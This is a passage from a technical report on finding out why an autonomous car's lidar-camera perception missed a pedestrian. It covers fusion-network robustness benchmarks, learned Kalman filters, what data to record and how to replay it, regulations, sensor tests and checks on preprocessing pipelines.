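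Yu and colleagues also tried training MVX-Net on the simulated faults. Its average score under camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average under lidar faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, and its score on clean data fell from 61.0 to 59.4. The extra training did not remove its dependence on lidar. Later benchmarks found the same weakness. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes it as a "geometric collapse" once the lidar signal is disrupted.

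### When a poor image spoils good lidar data

One might expect a fusion network with a bad camera image to do at least as well as a network with no camera. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, found that this isn't always so. They altered nuScenes images in eight ways, each at three levels of severity, and tested 33 networks, three of which combined cameras with lidar. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a network called BEVFusion produced these results:

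| Input | nuScenes detection score |
|---|---|
| Clean images and lidar | 71.4 |
| Lidar-only version | 69.3 |
| Completely black images and lidar | 68.0 |
| Darkened images and lidar | 67.9 |
| Darkened images, camera-only version | 10.8 |

With darkened images, the fusion network scored 1.4 points below the lidar-only version. The lidar data were the same in both cases, so the camera features must have interfered with how the network used them. Darkened images did at least as much harm as completely black ones, even though they still contained some information. With most other image faults, the network scored slightly above the lidar-only version, for example 69.8 with blurred images.

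The effect is small on average, but it misleads diagnosis. Suppose the fusion network missed the pedestrian and the lidar-only network would have detected them. An engineer who finds clear lidar returns from the pedestrian might conclude that the lidar branch is weak, even though the problem began with the image. Blaming the camera could also be wrong, since a healthy camera records dark images at night. If the specification includes night driving, the interference is a model flaw. A Kalman filter can prevent this kind of interference by rejecting a measurement whose innovation is too large.

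Xie and colleagues also cut the lidar's view to 90 degrees and left the cameras intact. The fusion network's average precision fell from 68.5 to 7.9. The same design trained on cameras alone reached 35.6, so the fusion network was using far less of the information in the images than it could have.

### What newer networks have improved

Developers have since made fusion networks much less fragile. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) presents ReliFusion, a network that gives each modality a reliability score between 0 and 1. It trains on intact and corrupted pairs of lidar and camera data, learning to place the features of intact pairs close together and those of corrupted pairs far apart. A small layer then computes a score from each modality's features, and the network multiplies each modality's contribution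 by its score before adding the two. Another part combines information from the six camera views and from earlier frames.

With every lidar point missing, ReliFusion reached an average precision of 24.6 on nuScenes, while TransFusion and the other networks in the 2022 benchmark had scored zero. ReliFusion's score was still well below the 34.9 of camera-only DETR3D. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed three of ReliFusion's components, its score fell to 5.1. Restoring the component that combines views and frames raised it to 17.2, restoring the cross-attention that merges the modalities raised it to 20.4, and restoring the reliability scores added the last 4.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from using the images better, rather than from estimating which sensor was healthy.

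Sadeghian and colleagues tested only whether a reliability score improved detection. They did not test whether, or by how much, the score fell for the right sensor when something broke, so it is unproven as the fault indicator that other fusion networks lack. Unlike ν²/S, the score has no known distribution in healthy operation, so an engineer would have to find a threshold by experiment. Even a correct low score for the camera would not distinguish a dirty lens from a wrongly resized image.

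Results from 2026 continue the trend. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a network trained with a modality randomly removed 15% of the time. It keeps 67.3% of its average precision when the lidar fails completely and 85.2% when the cameras do. Lidar still matters more, but losing it no longer prevents detection. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to an existing network to handle a missing or corrupted modality, and reports gains across a wide range of sensor faults.

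*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) studies a related task, panoptic segmentation, in which a network assigns each lidar point to a class and an object. It confirms that fusing a corrupted modality can give worse results than using one sound sensor, and reports that leading networks lost 5 to 16 points after sensor failures or calibration drift. A network that estimates each modality's uncertainty and gives less weight to uncertain image features lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure, while a strong competitor lost about 5.

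Another design, *SARFusion* (2026), chooses a camera, lidar or combined branch for each candidate object, based on the reliability of the whole scene and local evidence. An engineer could log that choice and see that the network had used only lidar for the pedestrian. The log would not show whether the choice was right, because the rule for making it is also learned. *SARFusion* notes that many earlier methods focus on predefined kinds of corruption, so their gains may not extend to a fault that nobody simulated.

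Newer networks clearly lose less accuracy when a sensor fails, but the overall progress is hard to measure exactly. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ in how they create faults, how severe the faults are and how they score the results, and it treats published scores only as context.

Better tolerance of a missing sensor doesn't make the fault easier to identify, and it may make it harder to notice. A detector that keeps two thirds of its precision without lidar could go on producing plausible lists of objects, so the car needs a check that doesn't rely on the detector's output to tell when the lidar has stopped.

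### Filters with learned parts

Some researchers reply that engineers can combine learning with diagnosis by keeping the structure of a Kalman filter and training only the parts that are hard to specify by hand. In *KalmanNet*, Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021) replaced only the calculation of the weight K. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory from one cycle to the next, computes K from the innovation and other recent changes. The filter still predicts each measurement and corrects its estimate by K times the innovation.

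Training adjusts the neural network to reduce the squared error of the final estimate. Engineers need approximate motion and observation models, but not the noise variances Q and R.

With KalmanNet, the engineer can again see the innovation in metres. Innovations that average +0.75 m still suggest a bias, and innovations that grow with closing speed suggest a delay. But KalmanNet doesn't compute the covariances P or S, so it does not show whether a particular innovation is unusually large.

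The weight alone cannot replace S. In the earlier range example, the camera had a weight of 0.25 because P⁻ was 0.25 and R was 0.75. Variances of 25 and 75 would give the same weight, but a 3-metre innovation would then score 0.09 instead of 9.0. An engineer could estimate typical innovations from a log of healthy driving, but that average wouldn't adapt to each situation as S does.

Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, added a second neural network to estimate P. They tested it on simulated motion along a line, where the state was position and speed. If P is right, the squared error divided by P (in its matrix form) should average 2, the number of state variables. Their filter averaged between 1.9 and 2.2, and an earlier learned filter between 3.2 and 27. This is a good result in a simple setting, but P describes the error of the estimate, and an engineer would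 also need the variance of the sensor's noise to get S.

*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) went further towards a usable test. The group, at Mercedes-Benz, gave radar, lidar and camera their own learned modules, so that each sensor has its own innovation and its own S. They also trained S directly, with a penalty for innovations that were improbable under it, because part of a network doesn't necessarily learn to represent what its designer intended. One version of the original KalmanNet has a memory unit intended to track S, but an earlier evaluation found that the contents of its memory units couldn't serve directly as variances.

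Mehrfard and colleagues tested their filter on lidar and camera data from nuScenes. The position statistic νᵀS⁻¹ν should fall within a set range for 90% of healthy values, but it did so only 59.8% of the time for one version of the filter and 63.9% for the other. Two conventional filters reached 48.3% and 54.2%, though the group had not tuned them closely to the data. The learned S was therefore better than that of the conventional filters, but still too inaccurate for the textbook thresholds.

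After removing the largest 5% of values, the group found medians of 0.22 and 0.28, where a correct S would give about 1.3. Most innovations were much smaller than S implied, so a test with the usual threshold would probably miss real faults more often than theory predicts.

### Learning the sensor model as well

Differentiable filters let engineers train more of the system. A programmer writes each step so that software can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the final error. Training can then adjust neural networks inside the filter, including those that model motion, set the noise variances and process raw images.

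Kloss and colleagues call the image-processing part a sensor network and describe it as a virtual sensor. From each image, it estimates a few quantities, such as an object's position, and a noise variance R. The filter subtracts its predicted position from the estimated one to get an innovation, and can compute S without predicting an image.

Lee and colleagues used such filters to combine vision with touch on a robot arm. In one design, an image filter and a touch filter each estimate an object's position, and another network sets the weight of each estimate. The weight shifted towards touch while the arm was pushing the object and back towards the image when contact ended. Lee and colleagues argue that seeing the separate estimates and weights would help engineers find where and why a failure happened. This is plausible, because an engineer could see at once if the image filter was wrong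 and the touch filter right. They tested accuracy when 40% or 80% of the images were black, but did not test whether anyone could identify a fault from the weights.

These filters and a typical fusion network leave an engineer with different amounts to work with:

| System | Innovation | Expected size of the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | For each sensor | Calculated from specified variances |
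| KalmanNet | Yes | None |
| Mehrfard and colleagues' filter | For each sensor | Learned |
| Differentiable Kalman filter | Between the virtual sensor's output and the prediction | Calculated, often from learned variances |
| Typical fusion network | None | None |

Learned variances can hide faults. Kloss and colleagues discuss an earlier differentiable filter that became more accurate when its parts were trained together, presumably because it learned to overestimate the motion noise. Such an overestimate can improve tracking but also makes S too large, so the filter misses faults. A virtual sensor may likewise output a large R when the lens is muddy. The filter then sensibly gives the image little weight, but the innovation test does not flag the fault. Logging R as well as the innovation helps, because a sudden rise in R may be the only sign of the fault.

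### Why this does not extend directly to raw images and points

All these filters start with something to track. Mehrfard and colleagues describe each object with 11 numbers, including its position, speed and size, and update them with measurements already assigned to that object. A detection network must first determine how many objects there are. If it never reports a pedestrian, there is no innovation for that pedestrian, as with an ordinary Kalman filter.

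The measurements in their experiment were also heavily processed. A separate network had turned the camera images into 3D boxes. For the lidar, the group used the dataset's ground-truth boxes, instead of a detector, to select each object's points. Much of what can go wrong in a fusion network had therefore either happened before the filter ran or could not happen.

A virtual sensor accepts raw images, but its innovation can't distinguish between the causes of a failure within the camera channel. An ordinary Kalman filter that receives distances from a camera network has the same limitation.

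A network could also predict features instead of images. Revach and colleagues mention methods that encode observations as learned values and track those values with a simple motion model. This produces a residual, but its units have no declared meaning. If training adjusts the encoder and the prediction together, a small residual shows only that the two agree. Revach and colleagues suggest learning the observation model too, so that KalmanNet could work with visual data, but leave this to future research.

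Engineers can also add a conventional tracker after a fusion network and compute innovations for the objects the network reports. A sudden jump in an object's position would then produce a large innovation. But that single innovation reflects the combined effect of all the sensors, their preprocessing and the network, so the jump could have come from any of them.

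## Recording the failure and testing the sensors

A learned fusion network doesn't produce an innovation for each sensor, so engineers have to diagnose its failures from recorded data. That data has to include much more than the list of detected objects.

### What the car has to save

Each kind of record answers a different question about the failure:

| Saved item | Question that has no answer without it |
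|---|---|
| Raw data from each sensor | Did the sensor register the pedestrian at all? |
| Capture and arrival times | Which image did the system pair with which lidar sweep, and how old was each? |
| Calibration files | Where on the ground did the software place each pixel? |
| Preprocessed inputs | Did the network receive what the preprocessing should have produced? |
| Model version and settings | Which weights and which reporting threshold produced the output? |
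| Intermediate features | At which stage on the car did the trace of the pedestrian disappear? |
| Outputs, including low scores | Was the pedestrian's score just under the threshold or close to zero? |

"Raw" has to mean the data as they left the sensor. If a car's network works on uncompressed images but the recorder keeps compressed ones, like those in nuScenes, the engineer will be testing an image that the network never received, and a faint figure at dusk may look different in it. The record should include the camera's exposure time and gain as well, because a wrong setting can also make an image dark.

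Six cameras like those on the nuScenes cars produce about 311 megabytes a second before compression, at three bytes per pixel, or 1.1 terabytes an hour. Instead of storing all of this, a car can keep the last 30 seconds, about 9 gigabytes, in a buffer and save them permanently when something triggers the recorder. A collision or hard braking is an obvious trigger, but neither occurs when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and happens to pass safely. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a car has no ground truth to compare its detections with while it is driving. It can only look for indirect signs of an error, such as a disagreement between modalities, an object that breaks the laws of physics, a detection that vanishes from one frame to the next, or unusual activity inside the network. Unless such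 signs also trigger the recorder, the archive will consist mostly of failures that led to a collision or hard braking.

### Replaying the failure

In a replay, an engineer runs the recorded data through the same software again. The engineer can then change one thing at a time and watch the result, but only if the unchanged replay fails the same way the car did.

A replay often differs from the original run because of timing. Suppose an image reached the car's computer 40 milliseconds late, and the network had already started processing the previous image, taken 83 milliseconds earlier. A workstation that reads the files in order of capture will pair the lidar sweep with the right image and may well detect the pedestrian. To reproduce the failure, the replay software has to deliver each image at its logged arrival time, or follow a log of which image went with which sweep. A network that merges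 data over time keeps values from earlier frames, so the replay has to begin several seconds before the failure or load those values from the record.

Arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) can also vary between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and some routines add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. Pooling camera features into a ground-plane grid can involve this kind of sum. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a score across a detector's reporting threshold.

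An engineer can measure this variation by replaying the same seconds many times. Suppose the car logged a score of 0.281 at the pedestrian's position, against a threshold of 0.300. If 100 replays give scores between 0.280 and 0.282, the replays reproduce the failure. If they give scores around 0.41, rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, and the replay probably differs in some way from what happened on the car. If the logged score and the replay scores had all been between 0.299 and 0.301, rounding would have decided the outcome.

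When a replay differs from the saved data, the engineer can compare the preprocessed inputs first, then the features, then the scores, and look for the cause at the first stage where the difference is larger than rounding. Many software libraries have a setting that fixes the order of additions, which makes replays repeatable. But with this setting the replay may use different routines from the car's, so the engineer should still check it against the logged scores. A replay on a different model of GPU needs the same check.

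Some failures will not recur on replay. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes transient faults, such as a bit flipped in the sensor data by electromagnetic interference, as difficult to reproduce. If the bit flipped before the recorder saved the data, the error is in the file and every replay will repeat it, but if it flipped later, in the computer's memory, the replay will run correctly. A failure that does not recur is therefore unlikely to come from the recorded sensor data or the network's weights, provided that the replay reproduces the timing correctly.

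### What regulators require

Current rules require much less than this. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, list 17 occurrences that the driving system must record, including its activation, the start of emergency operation, a detected collision and a failure of the system. For each one, the car saves a flag, the reason where appropriate, the date, time and position, and the software version. The rules don't require it to save images, point clouds or network outputs. The time need only be accurate to within one second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Failing to detect a pedestrian is not one of the 17 occurrences, so the car would record only a listed consequence, such as a detected collision.

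California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores technical information about the "status and operation" of the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That is closer to what a diagnosis needs. But a log recording only that the lidar was on and sending data would arguably fit the definition without showing whether the pedestrian was in the point cloud.

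The United Nations rules may go further. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) adds that vehicles must have a data storage system for safety-relevant data. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will be blocked if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

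Under the UN guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, such recorders should store time-stamped events and, around a trigger such as a collision, continuous data including vehicle motion and sensor information. An April proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording specifications again before the final version in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

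Fourteen seconds of images would show investigators whether the pedestrian was visible to a camera, but a replay also needs the lidar data, the calibration, the exact timing and the network itself. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, still describes it as a challenge to define a dataset that would explain collisions, near misses and emergency manoeuvres. Manufacturers can record more than the law requires, and they need to if they want to diagnose their own systems, but an outside investigator can count only on the required data.

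### Sorting the symptom

An engineer can use the recording to mark where the objects really were and classify the error. The network may miss an object, report one that isn't there, or report a real one in the wrong place, with the wrong class or too late. These categories can overlap. If the network places the pedestrian three metres to the left, a scoring program that matches objects only within two metres will count one missed pedestrian and one false detection. A late detection can also look like a position error, because the car has moved in the meantime.

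Each of these symptoms can originate in more than one layer of the system. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, tabulated faults from experiments with roadside sensors on a German motorway and in a city. When a sensor misses more objects than expected, its surface may be dirty, a parameter may be set wrongly, or the signal processing may be incorrect. They list five possible causes for too many false objects, including thermal noise from a defective component, echoes from a highly reflective object and deliberate spoofing. Readings at the wrong angle can come from incorrect signal processing or from a sensor that has turned, possibly after an accident, tampering or a blast of air from a passing vehicle. Incorrect signal processing can therefore cause all three errors.

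The network adds causes of its own. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, link poor generalization to missed objects, heavy computation to late results, and a lack of robustness to misclassification. The following table combines examples from these works with some from ordinary engineering practice:

| Symptom | Cause in the sensor | Cause in the preprocessing | Cause in the network |
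|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Dirt on the surface | A filter that deletes the object's points | Conditions unlike the training data |
| Invented | Thermal noise from a defective component | A ground filter that leaves road points in the cloud | Implausible output, such as a car in mid-air |
| Misplaced | A constant error in measured range | Calibration that no longer fits after a knock | A misjudged distance in the camera branch |
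| Misclassified | A damaged image chip that corrupts part of the picture | Colour channels in the wrong order | Sensitivity to a sticker designed to mislead it |
| Late | An unstable connection | A queue of images waiting for processing | Too many calculations for the car's computer |

The symptom is more useful for judging how dangerous a failure is. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights 18,356 times, and in 9,661 of those runs they altered the list of objects that reached its planner. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in angle, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds. The simulation left out the sensors and the network, because the planner receives the same wrong list whatever produced it.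 To find the cause, an engineer has to go back to the raw data.

### Tests on the raw data

Jombo and colleagues list nine types of sensor fault, including a constant bias, a stuck value, drift, excess noise, saturation and spikes. They describe sensors that deliver a single quantity, such as temperature or pressure. A camera delivers more than a million values per image, so the same faults take other forms. A stuck value can be one dead pixel or a whole frozen frame. Each test also has a harmless result that looks like a fault:

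| Fault | Evidence in the raw data | Harmless or external explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | Gaps of 167 milliseconds between images instead of 83 | The recorder lost the frame after the network had used it |
| Frozen frames | Successive images identical in every pixel | An image that is completely white or black |
| Saturation | Large areas at the highest pixel value | Low sun in front of the car |
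| Excess noise | Strong flicker in a still part of the scene | High gain, which a healthy camera uses at dusk |
| Blocked lens | A patch that stays the same while the car moves | The sky or the car's own bonnet |
| Bias | A constant error in the distance to a surveyed wall | A mistake in the survey |
| Drift | An error that grows from week to week | A mounting that is slowly working loose |
| Weak lidar | Too few points on a known surface | A wet surface that reflects the pulses away |

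A camera's noise changes from one image to the next even when nothing in the scene moves, so two identical images with different timestamps are strong evidence that the camera or its driver software has sent the same frame twice. An engineer has to run this test for frozen frames before the images are compressed, because compression can remove the noise.

To check for a blocked lens, the engineer can calculate how much each pixel varies over a minute of driving. Buildings, cars and road markings pass across most of the image, while pixels behind a spot of mud barely change. Pixels showing the sky and the bonnet also change little, so the engineer can rule them out by comparing the result with an earlier drive by the same camera. In an example from Nascimento and colleagues, something like an insect landed on a rear camera's lens, and the software that builds a 360-degree view drew a giant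 fly that seemed to block the surroundings.

Bias and drift are harder to find because each individual reading looks reasonable, so the engineer needs a reference outside the car. Suppose a lidar has beams 1.3 degrees apart and fires every third of a degree as it turns. A flat panel 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, 10 metres away, should return roughly 230 points. If each distance has a random error of 2 centimetres and the errors are independent, their average has a random error of only about 0.13 centimetres, so a bias of 5 centimetres is obvious. If the panel returned only 90 points, that would suggest a weak laser, a failing receiver or a dirty window.

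The point count depends heavily on distance. At 30 metres, the same panel returns about 25 points and a pedestrian only six to nine. Testing the lidar on large surfaces near the pedestrian is therefore better than testing it on the pedestrian alone.

A weak lidar can still return a normal number of points. Suppose a film of dirt lets through 60% of the light. The pulse crosses it twice, so only 36% of the usual signal returns. For a surface that fills the beam, the signal falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range falls to √0.36, or 60%, of its usual value. If the lidar could detect a dark coat that reflects 10% of the light at up to 45 metres, it now detects the coat only up to 27 metres and misses a pedestrian wearing it at 30 metres. A pale wall that reflects 80% remains detectable at up to 76 metres and still returns its full number of points. The fault shows in the intensity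 of those points, which most lidars record along with the distance. An engineer should therefore compare intensities as well as counts, or include a dark panel in the test.

Intermittent faults may not show up in any of these tests. Nascimento and colleagues give the example of a lidar connection that fails only under specific thermal conditions. The lidar will pass a workshop test, so that test can't replace the data from the moment of the failure. A record of the unit's temperature helps the engineer recreate the conditions.

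### Comparing what the sensors report

Some faults become visible only when an engineer compares one sensor's reports with another's. Geissler and colleagues call this plausibility checking and build it into a late-fusion system, in which each roadside sensor sends a list of tracked objects to a central computer. The computer first compares each report with what is known about that sensor, such as its field of view. It then compares different sensors' reports of the same object, and finally applies general rules to the merged list.

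Their method keeps "the object isn't there" apart from "this sensor can't tell". For each reported object, it multiplies two groups of factors, each between 0 and 1. Call the first product A. It covers how far the computer trusts the sensor in general, whether the object is inside the field of view and whether something else blocks the line of sight. Call the second product B. It covers the plausibility of the report itself. The method then divides a total belief of 1 among three possibilities:

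| Possibility | Belief | A = 0.9, B = 0.8 | A = 0.3, B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object exists | AB | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| The object does not exist | A(1 − B) | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Unknown | 1 − A | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In the last column, a truck partly blocks the view. Belief that the object exists and belief that it doesn't both fall, and most of the total moves to "unknown". A network's detection score doesn't separate "unknown" from belief that the object doesn't exist.

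Geissler and colleagues injected three typical faults into simulations and found that each left a characteristic pattern in the results of the plausibility checks. This is good evidence that the checks can show what kind of error a sensor is making, but weaker evidence that they can show its cause, because the researchers grouped faults with similar effects into classes and simulated one fault from each. A pattern typical of missed objects would fit a dirty surface and a wrong parameter equally well.

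The comparison also requires a separate list of objects from each sensor, which most learned fusion networks do not produce. An engineer can get these lists by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the recording. These detectors are also networks with their own flaws, so a person should look at the image and the point cloud before deciding that a sensor recorded nothing.

### A defective sensor or an unreadable scene

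A fault-free camera in thick fog and a camera with a clouded lens can record the same grey image. To tell them apart, an engineer needs a comparison in which the scene stays the same and the sensor changes, or the reverse.

The most direct test is to compare the sensor with another unit of the same type. If a second car drove down the street in the same minutes and its camera recorded the same grey images, the fog is the likely cause. If its images were clear, the first camera is suspect. An engineer can also swap the two cameras. If the fault moves with the camera, it is inside the camera. If it stays with the car, it is in the cable, the window in front of the camera or the computer. Two units that agree may still have the same fault, either because they share a design weakness or because both cars have driven the same salted road and have dirty lenses.

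Earlier and later recordings from the same unit help show when the problem began. Fog affects the whole image and then clears, while a scratch stays at the same pixels from day to day. Dirt is harder to identify this way because rain may wash it off before anyone looks.

The same weather affects different types of sensor differently. If the radar still detects cars 80 metres away but the camera and lidar both detect little beyond 40 metres, fog is a more likely explanation than two simultaneous defects. If only the lidar loses range, and only in one direction, a defect or dirt on that side is more likely. But radar may pick up only a weak echo from a pedestrian, so a missing radar detection is weak evidence that nobody was there.

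### The missed pedestrian

Suppose the car saved everything in the first table, and the replay also misses the pedestrian. The camera passes its tests. Its images arrived 83 milliseconds apart, and no two are identical. Their noise is high, but no higher than in other images from the same camera at the same gain. A person can make out a dark figure in the full-size image.

The point cloud contains no points where the pedestrian stood. The pale house front behind them returned its full number of points, so the lidar would also pass a simple point count. But the intensity of those points is 36% of what the same lidar recorded on the same wall that morning. Another car that passed at dusk recorded normal values, so the wall had not changed. The directions to either side show no such loss, and fog or rain would not weaken the pulses in only one direction. The lidar record is therefore a sensor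 anomaly, likely caused by a dirty lidar window.

To confirm this, the engineer can put a person in the same coat 30 metres from the car and record the scene before and after cleaning the window. If the points appear only after cleaning, dirt hid the pedestrian from the lidar. If they are still missing after cleaning, a healthy unit would have recorded the same gap, so it is a limit of the lidar rather than an anomaly.

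Even a confirmed anomaly may not have caused the miss. The pedestrian was visible in the image, and the network might have missed them with a perfect point cloud too. To find out, the engineer has to give the network a repaired point cloud and see whether it detects the pedestrian. A failed test can also be a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each have a 1% chance of rejecting a healthy sensor, the chance that at least one will is 18%.

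If the lidar passes every test, including the one for intensity, the engineer knows only that its record resembles a healthy one in the properties tested. Both sensors' records could be sound and still reach the network with the wrong timestamp, size or position.

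## Testing the preprocessing

Preprocessing errors rarely stop a program. A neural network accepts any grid of numbers of the right size, so it will still return a list of objects if the image has its red and blue channels swapped or is a tenth of a second old.

The data may also look normal to a person. Suppose a network expects pixel values from −1 for black to 1 for white, but the software on the car scales them from 0 to 1. Black pixels then have the value 0, which meant mid-grey in training, so the network receives a washed-out picture. An engineer who opens the data in an image viewer may see nothing wrong, because many viewers expect values from 0 to 1. The network will still detect many objects, and the engineer may blame a small loss of accuracy on the weather or a difficult route.

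Tests that examine only the network miss these errors. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a model before training. Six of nine real bugs that gave wrong results without an error message were in the surrounding code, where the tool could not detect them, and the same was true of 15 of 18 bugs from a second collection. Most of these bugs affected training, and only some involved data preparation, so the counts are only a rough guide to what goes wrong on a car.

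### Comparing two pipelines stage by stage

The main test is to run the same raw data through the deployed preprocessing and through a trusted reference, usually the code that prepared the training data, and compare the results after every step. Comparing only the final model inputs would reveal an error but not which step caused it. If the decoded and resized images match but the normalized ones don't, for example, the error is in the normalization.

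*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) presents an early tool for this purpose, designed for networks on phones and other small devices. A few extra lines of code in an app record the output of each step, adding at most 3 milliseconds per frame. A workstation then replays the same data through the reference pipeline and compares the two sets of outputs.

The tool can also test a suspected cause by undoing it. For example, if two images differ, it swaps the red and blue channels in one of them and compares again. If they now match, the channel order was wrong. The match is much stronger evidence than the original difference, because few other errors would disappear after that swap.

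Qiu and colleagues measured the cost of four common bugs by introducing them one at a time into image classifiers:

| Bug | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Interpolating between pixels instead of averaging over an area | 1–3% |
| Channel order | Blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue | 7–19% |
| Normalization | Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Rotation | Image turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

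Preprocessing errors affected object detectors less. Wrong channel order or normalization lowered their mean average precision by up to 4%, and a different resizing method changed it by only 0.1%. An engineer is unlikely to notice a 0.1% change in a detector's score, but the comparison can reveal the mismatch from a single image.

The same test works for lidar. An engineer can count the points on the missed pedestrian after each step. If the raw cloud has eight points on the pedestrian and none remain after ground removal, the ground filter deleted them. If the reference pipeline deletes them too, the car's software correctly reproduces the training pipeline, and the weakness is in the design they share.

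### How large a difference matters

Two correct preprocessing pipelines rarely produce identical output. Software libraries decode JPEG files with slightly different arithmetic, and they differ more in how they shrink images. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) notes that some libraries widen the area they average over, while another blurs the image first.

The choice of interpolation method can matter for a distant pedestrian. When the network described earlier reduces a 1600-pixel-wide image to 704, each new pixel represents about five old ones. Plain bilinear interpolation calculates it from only four, so some of the original detail is lost.

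*SysNoise* (2023) measured how networks perform when the software around them differs from the software used in training. When the resizing method changed, the Faster R-CNN detector lost a mean of 1.1 points of average precision and a maximum of 3.2, far more than in Qiu's test. The methods included cruder ones, such as copying the nearest pixel. Changing the JPEG decoder had almost no effect on the detector, but a classifier with a similar backbone lost a full point.

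When all the mismatches occurred together, including some inside the network and in the final calculation of the boxes, the detector lost 10.7 points, close to the sum of the separate worst-case losses. Mismatches that an engineer would dismiss individually can therefore add up to a serious failure.

An engineer can decide which differences to ignore by running both pipelines on a few thousand images from a healthy car and recording how much their outputs normally differ. A difference of one brightness level out of 255 may be routine, while a difference of 50 would need an explanation.

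Average accuracy is a poor basis for this decision because it can hide changed outputs. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image classifiers to formats for other hardware. One conversion to 8-bit numbers changed 4.1% of a network's decisions but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 points, because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Every version received the same preprocessed input, so the conversion alone caused the changes. None of the 34 conversions that strictly kept the original 32-bit precision changed a decision.

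Rane also tested converted image classifiers on only the 200 images about which the original network had been least certain. This exposed all 40 of the classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. An engineer could test a change in preprocessing similarly, using recorded scenes in which an object's score was close to the reporting threshold, but Rane tried the method only on conversions of the network itself.

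### When the reference is missing

The people who deploy a network often don't have the code that prepared its training data. Qiu and colleagues describe engineers writing their own reference pipelines, which can repeat the mistake the engineers are looking for. If an engineer wrongly believes the network expects values from 0 to 1, the deployed and reference pipelines will both be wrong and the comparison will pass.

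Without a reference, an engineer may be unable to tell a preprocessing error from a damaged network. A network's first layer multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate weights and adds the results, so swapping the red and blue values has the same effect as swapping their weights. The engineer therefore can't tell from the output whether the preprocessing reordered the image or a conversion program reordered the weights, and has to check the input and the weight file separately.

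In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this equivalence for repairs. They gave an AI agent camera-based networks that might have a fault in their preprocessing, their stored weights or the way other software read their outputs. The agent could run each network on a limited number of images and edit its weights, but had no original network for comparison. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 sound ones alone.

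The agent made mistakes that anyone diagnosing a fault this way could repeat. When a network had two faults, the first could mask the second. On one type of network, the agent declared faults absent when they lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Li and colleagues still recommend comparing with the original model where it is available. Developers of other AI software also rely on this method. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 resolved accuracy bugs in programs that run language models and found that developers had compared the faulty program with another one in about half of the cases.

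### Projecting lidar points onto the image

A reference pipeline can't reveal an error in data that it shares with the deployed one. If both read the same outdated calibration file, or the same wrong timestamps, they will put the lidar points in the same wrong place. To find such an error, the engineer has to compare the pipelines' output with the scene. The simplest way is to draw the lidar points on the camera image and check whether they land on the right objects.

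A point that is X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000. If the camera has turned sideways by one degree, points near the centre of the image shift by 1,000 × tan 1°, or about 17 pixels, at any range. If the camera is 0.1 metres to the side of its recorded position, points 15 metres ahead shift by 1,000 × 0.1/15, or about 7 pixels, and more distant points shift less.

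When the car is parked, a delay shifts only moving objects. In 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second walks 0.15 metres, which is 10 pixels in the image at a distance of 15 metres, while buildings and lamp posts stay in place.

| Error | Shift at 15 m | Shift at 30 m | Shift at 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by 1 degree | 17 pixels | 17 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Camera 0.1 m to the side | 7 pixels | 3 pixels | 2 pixels |
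| Delay of 0.1 s, crossing pedestrian | 10 pixels | 5 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Delay of 0.1 s, static object, parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

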